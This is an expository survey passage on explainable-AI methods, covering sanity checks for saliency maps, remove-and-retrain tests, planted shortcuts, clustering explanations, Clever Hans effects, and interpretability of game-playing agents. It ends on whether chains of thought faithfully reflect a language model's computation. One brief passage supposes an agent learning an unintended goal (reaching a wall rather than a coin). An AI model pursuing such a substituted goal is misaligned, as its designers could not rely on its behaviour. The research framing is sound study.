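The weight $\alpha_k$ is how much the score changes, on average, when one cell of grid $k$ is raised. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last grids have 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM can therefore show which part of a photograph raised the score for "dog", but it can't pick out details as fine as individual hairs.

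Two common add-ons are SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail.

### Randomizing the network's weights

A map that explains a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on networks trained to recognize photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing. They replaced the weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output layer, and compared the map after each stage with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on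 the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Researchers have since applied random-network tests to tools for explaining language models.

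Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after several rounds of randomization. Its rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero after randomizing only the last layer.

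The factor $x_i - x'_i$ explains much of this. With a black baseline, every network gives a black pixel an attribution of exactly zero. Suppose 80 per cent of an image is black, and two unrelated networks give the remaining pixels independent random values that are positive as often as negative. The rank correlation between the two maps is about 0.98 if signs are ignored and 0 if they are included. A person comparing the maps would probably notice the shared shape and miss the signs.

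Critics have raised two kinds of objection to the randomization test, the first of which concerns the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a standard digit image contains nothing but the digit. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and an untrained network that responds to shapes may produce the same map. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, the image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

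On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that mattered, and their maps differed visibly from an untrained network's. The comparison uses example images rather than a score, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) makes the general point that failing the test on one combination of method, network and task does not show that a method ignores the weights elsewhere. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

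The second objection concerns how the maps are compared. One of the measures in the 2018 study, the structural similarity index (SSIM), includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, conclude that a worthless map can get an almost perfect score, and that noisy gradient maps have an unfair advantage.

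Randomizing from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain grass, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. On an occlusion test, which covers parts of the image with a blurred copy and measures the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the ranking from the randomization test.

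A narrower version of the 2018 result still holds. On ordinary photographs, a guided backpropagation map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so a sharp and sensible map is no evidence that the network uses the highlighted parts of the image.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A weakness of occlusion, as of all deletion tests, is that the network has never seen such damaged images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with a ResNet-50 that was 76.68 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each test image with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the fall had come from the unfamiliar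 images rather than from lost information.

The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) removes the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains five new networks from scratch, and averages their accuracy. Removing the pixels a network needs should lower its accuracy, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. Random removal and an edge detector serve as controls, since neither depends on the network.

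An experiment with artificial data shows the benefit of retraining. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information, and the researchers deliberately ranked the 12 useless ones as most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

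The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, one of birds and one of food, after 90% of the pixels were removed.

| Ranking used to remove pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
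| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

All three basic maps did worse than random removal. With only 10 per cent of the pixels removed, however, guided backpropagation beat random removal on the bird photographs, at 58.5 per cent against 60.1. Part of the problem was ranking pixels by signed value, which put those that counted strongly against a class last. Ranking by absolute value lifted all three maps slightly above random.

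SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, was no better than a single map. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the difference but noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

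The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose a network distinguishes wolves from huskies only by the snow in the background. A faithful map highlights the snow. Once the snow is removed from the training images, a new network can learn to recognize the animals, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but reply that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network. A good score is therefore more informative than a bad one. They add that testing several levels of removal should expose redundant information through a sudden drop in accuracy.

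A method may also score well partly because its maps are smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Removing up to 70 per cent of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy, whereas Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that the test favoured smooth maps. When they blurred the maps from their own method, its score rose to about Grad-CAM's level, although blurring uses nothing from the network and so cannot add information about it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that a network can fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing region. The same bias may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared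 and VarGrad.

### Planted shortcuts

Image networks often learn shortcuts, and finding them is a major reason for wanting saliency maps. One network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner used. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such shortcuts so that they knew what a correct map should show. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, which the network sorted by bone age. The planted signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared only in images of one class.

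To test whether a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to images it had assigned to other classes. They considered the network faulty if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class associated with the signal, and sound if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every signal and class. They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the saliency maps of images containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity.

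| Similarity to a map of the tag alone (faulty network / sound network) | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the faulty network relied on it. Guided backpropagation, which had done worst in the randomization test, came closest to the ideal map. But the maps also highlighted the tag for sound networks that ignored it, so a user could easily mistake a sound network for a faulty one. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the sound network than for the faulty one. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background.

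A user who does not know about the tag may only look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and sound networks' maps of such images and concluded that the maps would not help the user detect the fault. Their similarity scores clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, whose maps were fairly similar, at 0.64 to 0.75. The other methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42, so their maps did differ between the two networks. A better argument for the conclusion is that a user normally has only one network, with no second map for comparison, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image.

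The study also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). SmoothGrad was the only saliency map they saw. Participants who had not been told about planted signals gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation, and gave the sound network a 4 either way. The maps seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the faulty network. Its median rating with SmoothGrad was still 3 when participants were warned about possible signals. Only participants who were warned and also saw TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a user-specified concept, rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2.

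*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the overall verdict and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Other tests with known answers give mixed results. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues, who found that attributions on artificial reasoning tasks often credited irrelevant features, even in simple settings. Yet the maps were accurate on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks. A map's accuracy on one artificial task is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

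### Agreement with radiologists

Saliency maps can also be checked against doctors' annotations. Saporta and colleagues (2022) used radiologists' outlines of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods they tried, but every method did worse than a human radiologist. Their set of outlines, CheXlocalize, is now a standard test. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, trained on 223,414 X-rays and then used CheXlocalize to compare three relatives of Grad-CAM with its own self-explaining network.

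Studies that compare saliency maps with radiologists' outlines usually report two measures. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's brightest point lies inside the radiologist's outline. Intersection over union is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or one third.

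Both measure agreement with experts, so they test plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a network detects an enlarged heart from a hospital tag in the corner of the image, a faithful map scores zero, while a program that highlights the middle of the chest in every image, without using the network at all, scores well. The outlines are still the right standard if the map is meant to direct a doctor's attention to the disease, because how the network reached its answer then matters little.

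### High scores through a different pathway

Insertion and deletion are among the most common tests of saliency maps. An insertion test starts from a blank image, adds pixels in the order the map ranks them, and averages the probability of the original class as they are added. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so a low average is better. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that a map can do very well on insertion even when the partly filled images activate different internal features from those behind the original prediction. The paper calls this pathway rerouting.

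To demonstrate it, they wrote an optimizer that searches directly for the ranking with the highest insertion score. Then, for each original image, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss weakened the prediction most, until the probability had fallen by half. With those channels still off, they repeated the insertion test and recorded what share of the score remained. If a map depends on the original computation, much of its score should disappear. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A dash means the main comparison gives no value for that map.

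| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of insertion score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| Optimized for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Optimized, with internal activity constrained | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

The optimized map had by far the best insertion score and kept 82 per cent of that score when the channels that had supported the original prediction were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any map, so the other maps' losses in the last column come from the particular channels removed. In another check, Zhang and McMillan gave the optimizer a category to aim for and an all-black image, which contained nothing to recognize. Across five convolutional networks, the optimizer still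 produced the chosen category for 93 to 100 per cent of targets.

Their remedy blocks any optimization step that would push the network's internal activity further from its values on the original image. The constrained map lost most of the extra insertion score, but its dependence on the original channels returned to Grad-CAM's level, and the black-image trick worked only 0.1 per cent of the time.

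This is mainly evidence against the insertion test. The rerouting appeared in a map optimized for insertion, and Grad-CAM and the other established methods in the comparison showed much less of it. The measure is also limited because every partly filled image changes a network's internal activity, and no threshold separates harmless changes from serious ones. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer that processes an image as a set of patches, a similar measure did not distinguish the optimized map (0.453) from two established methods (0.467 and 0.462).

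In the table, integrated gradients also has the worst insertion score and the best deletion score. Insertion resembles sufficiency and deletion resembles comprehensiveness, so it is not surprising that the two scores conflict. The deletion score may also be good partly because removal leaves scattered holes that confuse the network, since images in the retraining test kept most of their useful information after the same kind of removal.

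### Which map suits which purpose

| Map | Random weights | Remove and retrain | Planted tag, when the user knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | changes | worse than random at 90% removal | found, with false alarms |
| Integrated gradients | signs change, outline stays | worse than random at 90% removal | found, with false alarms |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes on ordinary photographs | worse than random at 90% removal | found most clearly, with false alarms |
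| Grad-CAM | changes | good on tiny photographs, perhaps because it is smooth | not in the study |

Grad-CAM has the best support for showing roughly which region of an image raised a class score, provided the network is convolutional. The plain gradient is exact, but it only measures how the score responds to very small changes in the image. Integrated gradients divides the difference in score between the image and a baseline among the pixels, so its users should keep the signs of the attributions and avoid a black baseline if dark objects matter. Guided backpropagation can help someone look for a visible mark they already suspect, but the sharpness of its maps is not a reason to prefer it. A hospital could not use any map in these studies to rule out learned shortcuts in its network.

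A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, by pasting the mark into other images and counting how many predictions change.

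## Clustering algorithms and game-playing agents

The models in the earlier sections give each input a score, and an attribution method divides up that score. A clustering algorithm such as k-means only assigns each customer or document to a group, and there is no right answer to check the assignment against. A game-playing agent does compute a score for each possible move, but a move may make sense only as part of a long sequence. Researchers have adapted attribution methods to both and have also searched agents' networks for concepts and plans.

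### Rewriting k-means as a neural network

In k-means, the user chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the data. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The fitted model is just the list of centres.

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, found a score in this model that attribution methods can divide. Let $\mu_c$ be the centre of the point's own cluster and $\mu_k$ another centre. The evidence for cluster $c$ over cluster $k$ is how much farther the point $x$ lies from $\mu_k$, in squared distance:

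$$h_k(x) = \lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2 = 2(\mu_c-\mu_k)^{\top}x + \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

The squared terms in $x$ cancel, so $h_k$ is linear and can serve as one unit in the first layer of a neural network. The second layer takes the smallest $h_k$ among the competing clusters, which is positive exactly when $x$ is nearer to $\mu_c$ than to any other centre. The network reproduces the k-means assignments without retraining. Because a negative output does not show which other cluster the point belongs to, each cluster needs its own network, as *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) notes in an application to share prices.

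If two clusters have centres (0,0) and (4,0), a point at (1,3) has squared distances of 1 + 9 = 10 and 9 + 9 = 18 from them, so it belongs to the cluster at (0,0) by a margin of 8. The first feature contributes 9 − 1 = 8 to that margin, and the second contributes 9 − 9 = 0. The second feature therefore doesn't affect which cluster the point belongs to, even though the point is more unusual for its cluster in that feature than in the first.

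Kauffmann and colleagues divide the score using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back layer by layer and divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The simplest LRP rule gives a different answer in this example. The network's output is $-8x_1 + 16$, so at $x_1 = 1$ the rule assigns −8 to the first feature and 16 to the constant.

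This happens because the simple rule uses (0,0) as its baseline, which here is the centre of the point's own cluster, and moving from that centre to the point reduces the evidence from 16 to 8. Splitting the distances feature by feature amounts to comparing the point with the midpoint between the centres, where the evidence is zero. The midpoint is the better baseline for explaining why the point is in this cluster rather than the other. Kauffmann and colleagues warn that a baseline of zero can lie far from the data and describe rules that use closer baselines.

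A third cluster centred at (0,8) would be at a squared distance of 1 + 25 = 26 from the point, giving a margin of 16, all of it from the second feature. A strict minimum uses only the closest competitor, so the second feature still gets no credit, even though it alone keeps the point out of the third cluster. The method can use a smoothed minimum, which shares the credit among competitors but gives most to the closest. It can also explain the assignment against each competitor separately.

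Kauffmann and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with the clusters fixed in advance to match the ten digits. For a 3, it highlighted areas on the left that would turn the digit into an 8 if filled in. Replacing the pixels it ranked highest reduced the evidence for the cluster faster than replacing those ranked highest by two simple gradient methods. Variants of LIME and integrated gradients did better, but they had the advantage of using the same reference image as the test. They also need much more computing to find that image.

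Another experiment grouped messages from 20 mailing lists. The clusters scored only 45 per cent against the lists on a standard purity measure, normally a poor result. Yet for two messages from different lists in the same cluster, the method highlighted "evidence" and related words such as "court" and "warrant". Kauffmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the clusters are meaningful. They are judging plausibility from a few messages, so this is weaker support than the pixel test.

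### Why these clusters and why this number

An attribution for one point takes the centres as given. Suppose four customers sit at the corners of a rectangle, (0,0), (0,3), (4,0) and (4,3), and the user asks for two clusters. Separating left from right puts the centres at (0,1.5) and (4,1.5), and the squared distances to them add up to 9. Separating top from bottom gives a worse total of 16, but k-means stops there if it starts there, because every customer is already with the nearest centre.

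For the customer at (0,0), the explanation names only the first feature after the left–right split and only the second after the top–bottom split, and both explanations are exact. Changing the units can also change which split is better. If the second feature is a number of years and the user records it in half-years, its values double, and the totals become 36 for left–right and 16 for top–bottom.

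The explanation also leaves out why there are two clusters. The total that k-means minimizes can't be used to choose the number of clusters, because adding a cluster never raises the lowest possible total, which reaches zero when each customer has a separate cluster. A lender with several good models can at least compare their predictions with actual repayments, but a user of k-means has no such record and has to justify the scale, the starting points and the number of clusters by what the clusters are for.

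The method covers k-means and variants that first transform the data, for example with a neural network. Kauffmann and colleagues left for later work other kinds of clustering, such as hierarchical clustering, which builds clusters within clusters, and DBSCAN, which joins points in dense regions.

### Irrelevant features in models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained without labels for any particular task, and fit a small classifier to its internal representation of each input. A flaw in the foundation model can then affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such flaws. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner.

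BiLRP extends LRP to a case with no class score, explaining why a model represents two images as similar. The similarity is the dot product of the two representations, and BiLRP divides it among pairs of regions, with one region from each image.

They first studied PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed the disease. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but this overall score hid poor performance on the GitHub images. The classifier was correct on all the NIH test images, while on the GitHub images its accuracy was 75.2 per cent and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the negative cases. The 40 per cent figure is imprecise because the test set had only 25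 negative images from GitHub. Using BiLRP, they traced the similarity between positive X-rays to text printed on both images.

The researchers then tested three general-purpose models on photographs of trucks and fish. They added a logo to every truck photograph, so a logo no longer helped to identify garbage trucks. They kept only the fish photographs with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table shows accuracy (%), and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

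| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive features | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck results are good evidence for BiLRP. It showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by the text of a logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the truck itself. When every photograph had a logo, only CLIP lost much accuracy. The saliency maps in the planted-tag study could not reliably make this kind of distinction between networks. The fish results are less clear. BiLRP showed all three models responding to people instead of fish, but CLIP lost only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, while the network trained with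 labels lost 2.0.

The researchers trace these behaviors mainly to the training procedures. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and they can do that using only a person in the middle of the picture. CLIP learns to match images with captions, so printed text and faces are useful clues. So more data of the same kind might not remove the problem.

Anomaly detectors have a similar weakness. A factory can train one on pictures of defect-free products and have it flag anything that looks different. The researchers examined a simple detector that measures how far a picture is from its nearest neighbours in the training set. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, averaged 0.92 out of 1 across five kinds of product, but LRP showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background.

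When the researchers switched to a smoother way of shrinking the pictures, the score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 per cent. The new pictures had better quality but lacked the fine detail that had raised the anomaly scores. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, points out that less noise can cause errors in such a detector, just as more noise can. Blurring every picture before the detector processed it brought the score back to 0.93. The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 and also recovered with blurring.

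An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), compared explanations with marked defects and found that every detector it tested relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases. Agreement with marked defects, like agreement with radiologists' outlines, is a weaker test of an explanation than using it to predict a failure and then producing that failure, as the researchers did in the later work.

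### What an explanation of one move leaves out

An agent in reinforcement learning observes a state $s$, and its policy gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(s,a)$. Anyone can apply LIME or a saliency map to that probability, just as they would to the probability of a class. But the agent learned the policy by trying to maximize the expected return,

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots\bigr],$$

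where $R$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose turning left brings a reward of 1 at the next step, while turning right brings 2 but only at the fourth step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning right is worth $2 \times 0.9^3 = 1.46$, so it is better. With $\gamma = 0.7$, it is worth only 0.69, so turning left is better. The discount factor and the future rewards are not features of the current state, so an attribution over the state's features cannot include them.

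Explanations based only on a policy's inputs and outputs also leave out the agent's goal. If a designer always puts a coin next to the right-hand wall, an agent rewarded for touching the coin and another rewarded for touching the wall may learn identical policies. Their explanations will then be identical too, even though the agents were trained for different goals and further training could make their policies diverge.

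An agent's training history is also harder to explain than a supervised model's. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why explanation methods for supervised learning do not carry over easily to reinforcement learning. Rewards can arrive long after the actions that led to them, it is hard to work out which action was responsible, and the training examples are not independent, because each action affects what the agent observes next. A chance event early in training can therefore determine which situations the agent ever learns about.

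### Testing claims about Atari agents

Researchers have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from saliency maps of game-playing agents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They ran further experiments for only three of the claims. Some claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver who was then "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at".

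Atrey and colleagues tested three of their own claims by changing the game rather than the pixels. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which a program can move any object, and trained agents on Breakout and Amidar. Moving an object in Toybox produces a normal screen, whereas an ordinary saliency method might blur part of the screen and produce a picture the game could never show.

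In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel at one side so the ball can get behind the wall. Saliency maps often highlight this tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and it did not follow the tunnel properly even when they also moved the ball and paddle.

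In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, often because it died early, but the maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly highlighted the displayed score, since the agent's play depended on it, but they did not show how changing it would affect play.

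The remaining claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. During normal play, one enemy's highlighting had a weak correlation with its distance from the player (−0.28), in the direction the claim predicts. When the researchers moved that enemy closer or farther away, the correlation was −0.03.

These experiments are stronger evidence against the claims made about agents from saliency maps than against the maps themselves. Atrey and colleagues assumed that an agent with a concept of a tunnel should respond to it anywhere. An agent that had only memorized what to do at certain positions would respond differently when the tunnel moved, so a faithful map would change too. The study covered only two games and one learning algorithm, but its conclusion that saliency maps can suggest, not confirm, hypotheses about agents does not depend on how well the maps work in other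 games.

### Shapley values for actions and their consequences

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome. They illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. The car turns right, but a left turn would also have led to the destination, by a route of the same length.

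Suppose the car ignores distances and turns at random if it cannot see a direction. Suppose also that someone forecasting the journey's length would guess 6 miles without the sign and 10 with it. The Shapley values are then as follows.

| What the values explain | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outcome: miles the car drives | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: forecast of miles | 0 | 4 |

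The direction determines the car's turn but doesn't affect the length of the journey. The distance matters only to the forecast. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier version of the work, warned that people who look only at the policy's Shapley values can draw wrong conclusions about which features matter to an agent's performance.

As with loans, the values depend on how the method treats missing features. Beechey and colleagues describe a second car that turns right if it sees either "right" or "10 miles". With the full sign in view, it behaves exactly like the first car, but direction and distance now get 0.25 each. Their general method averages the policy over the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. This is conditional averaging, so it can credit a feature the agent ignores. The weights also depend on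 the policy, so an agent that starts taking different routes can get a different explanation for the same decision.

To compute an outcome value, the method hides some features from the agent in one state, lets it play normally everywhere else, and measures the change in expected return. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this requires solving a separate learning problem for every combination of a state and a subset of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 states and 1,024 subsets, or about a million problems.

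FastSVERL trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values for all states together. One network learns how the agent would act with some features hidden, another can estimate the resulting returns, and a third learns the Shapley values, using the same weights as Kernel SHAP. If training found the best possible fit, a flexible enough network would provably give exact Shapley values for the agent's behaviour in every state it visits. In practice nobody can be sure that training has found that fit, so the user has to trust one trained network to explain another. Because the estimates cover all states, FastSVERL can update them as the agent learns instead of starting again.

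### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Shapley values need features that mean something to people, and a single square of a chessboard means little. Researchers have instead looked for larger concepts inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes, simple models that try to predict a concept, such as material balance or king safety, from a network's internal activity. Probes at different layers and stages of training showed that many human concepts became easier to predict as AlphaZero learned.

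This fills in some of the training history that an attribution leaves out. But a successful probe shows only that the network contains the information, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. Probing for concepts people have already named also cannot find new ones.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for new chess concepts in AlphaZero. The researchers looked through the network's internal activity for patterns that might represent concepts, and kept those that helped another network to learn and that did not appear in human games. They tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, on positions that illustrated the concepts. All four tried some positions, studied AlphaZero's choices and then did better on new positions.

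The players' improvement suggests that even the best players could learn something from the positions. Four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice with unusual puzzles. They also learned from examples of good moves, so the improvement does not show that they understood AlphaZero's reasons as the network represents them.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that solves such levels although its designers gave it no planning procedure. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off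 it. Together, the predictions map the agent's future route.

The researchers then changed the network's internal activity to represent a different route, and the agent tended to follow the new one. This step, which the AlphaZero probing work lacked, shows that the agent's moves depend on the route information the probes detected. During training, the agent also began to form these plans at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra computation before moving.

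The table compares how far each approach covers what an attribution for a single move leaves out.

| Approach | Expected future | Training history | Test by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps of Atari agents | no | no | changes to the game did not support three claims |
| Shapley values for outcomes | as one number, the expected return | no | part of the definition |
| Human concepts in AlphaZero | no | when each concept appears | no |
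| New concepts in AlphaZero | through example moves | no | taught to another network and to four players |
| Plans in the Sokoban agent | the coming moves in a level | when planning appears | changes to internal activity changed the route |

The Sokoban study gives the most complete account of why an agent makes a particular move, but it covers one kind of network in a game with simple rules and a small grid. The AlphaZero studies examine a much stronger agent and explain less of its play. AlphaZero also chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, so even a full account of the concepts in its network would leave out what the search adds.

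None of these approaches recovers the goal from the agent itself. That matters little in chess or Sokoban, where the designers wrote the reward and anyone can read it. It would matter more for an agent like the one trained to touch a coin that was always next to a wall, because the agent could have learned to reach the wall instead. The simplest way to check is to move the coin.

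## Language models explained by their own written reasoning

Unlike the agents in the last section, which output only moves, a language model can write out reasons for its answers. Developers ask or train the model to work through a problem step by step, and the text it writes before the answer is called its chain of thought. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model might write that the third side is $\sqrt{25+144} = 13$ cm and that the sides add up to 30 cm. A reader can check every line, and so may take the text as a record of how the model got its answer.

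Many researchers also treat a model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the text reflecting the model's internal computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the papers based on excerpts.

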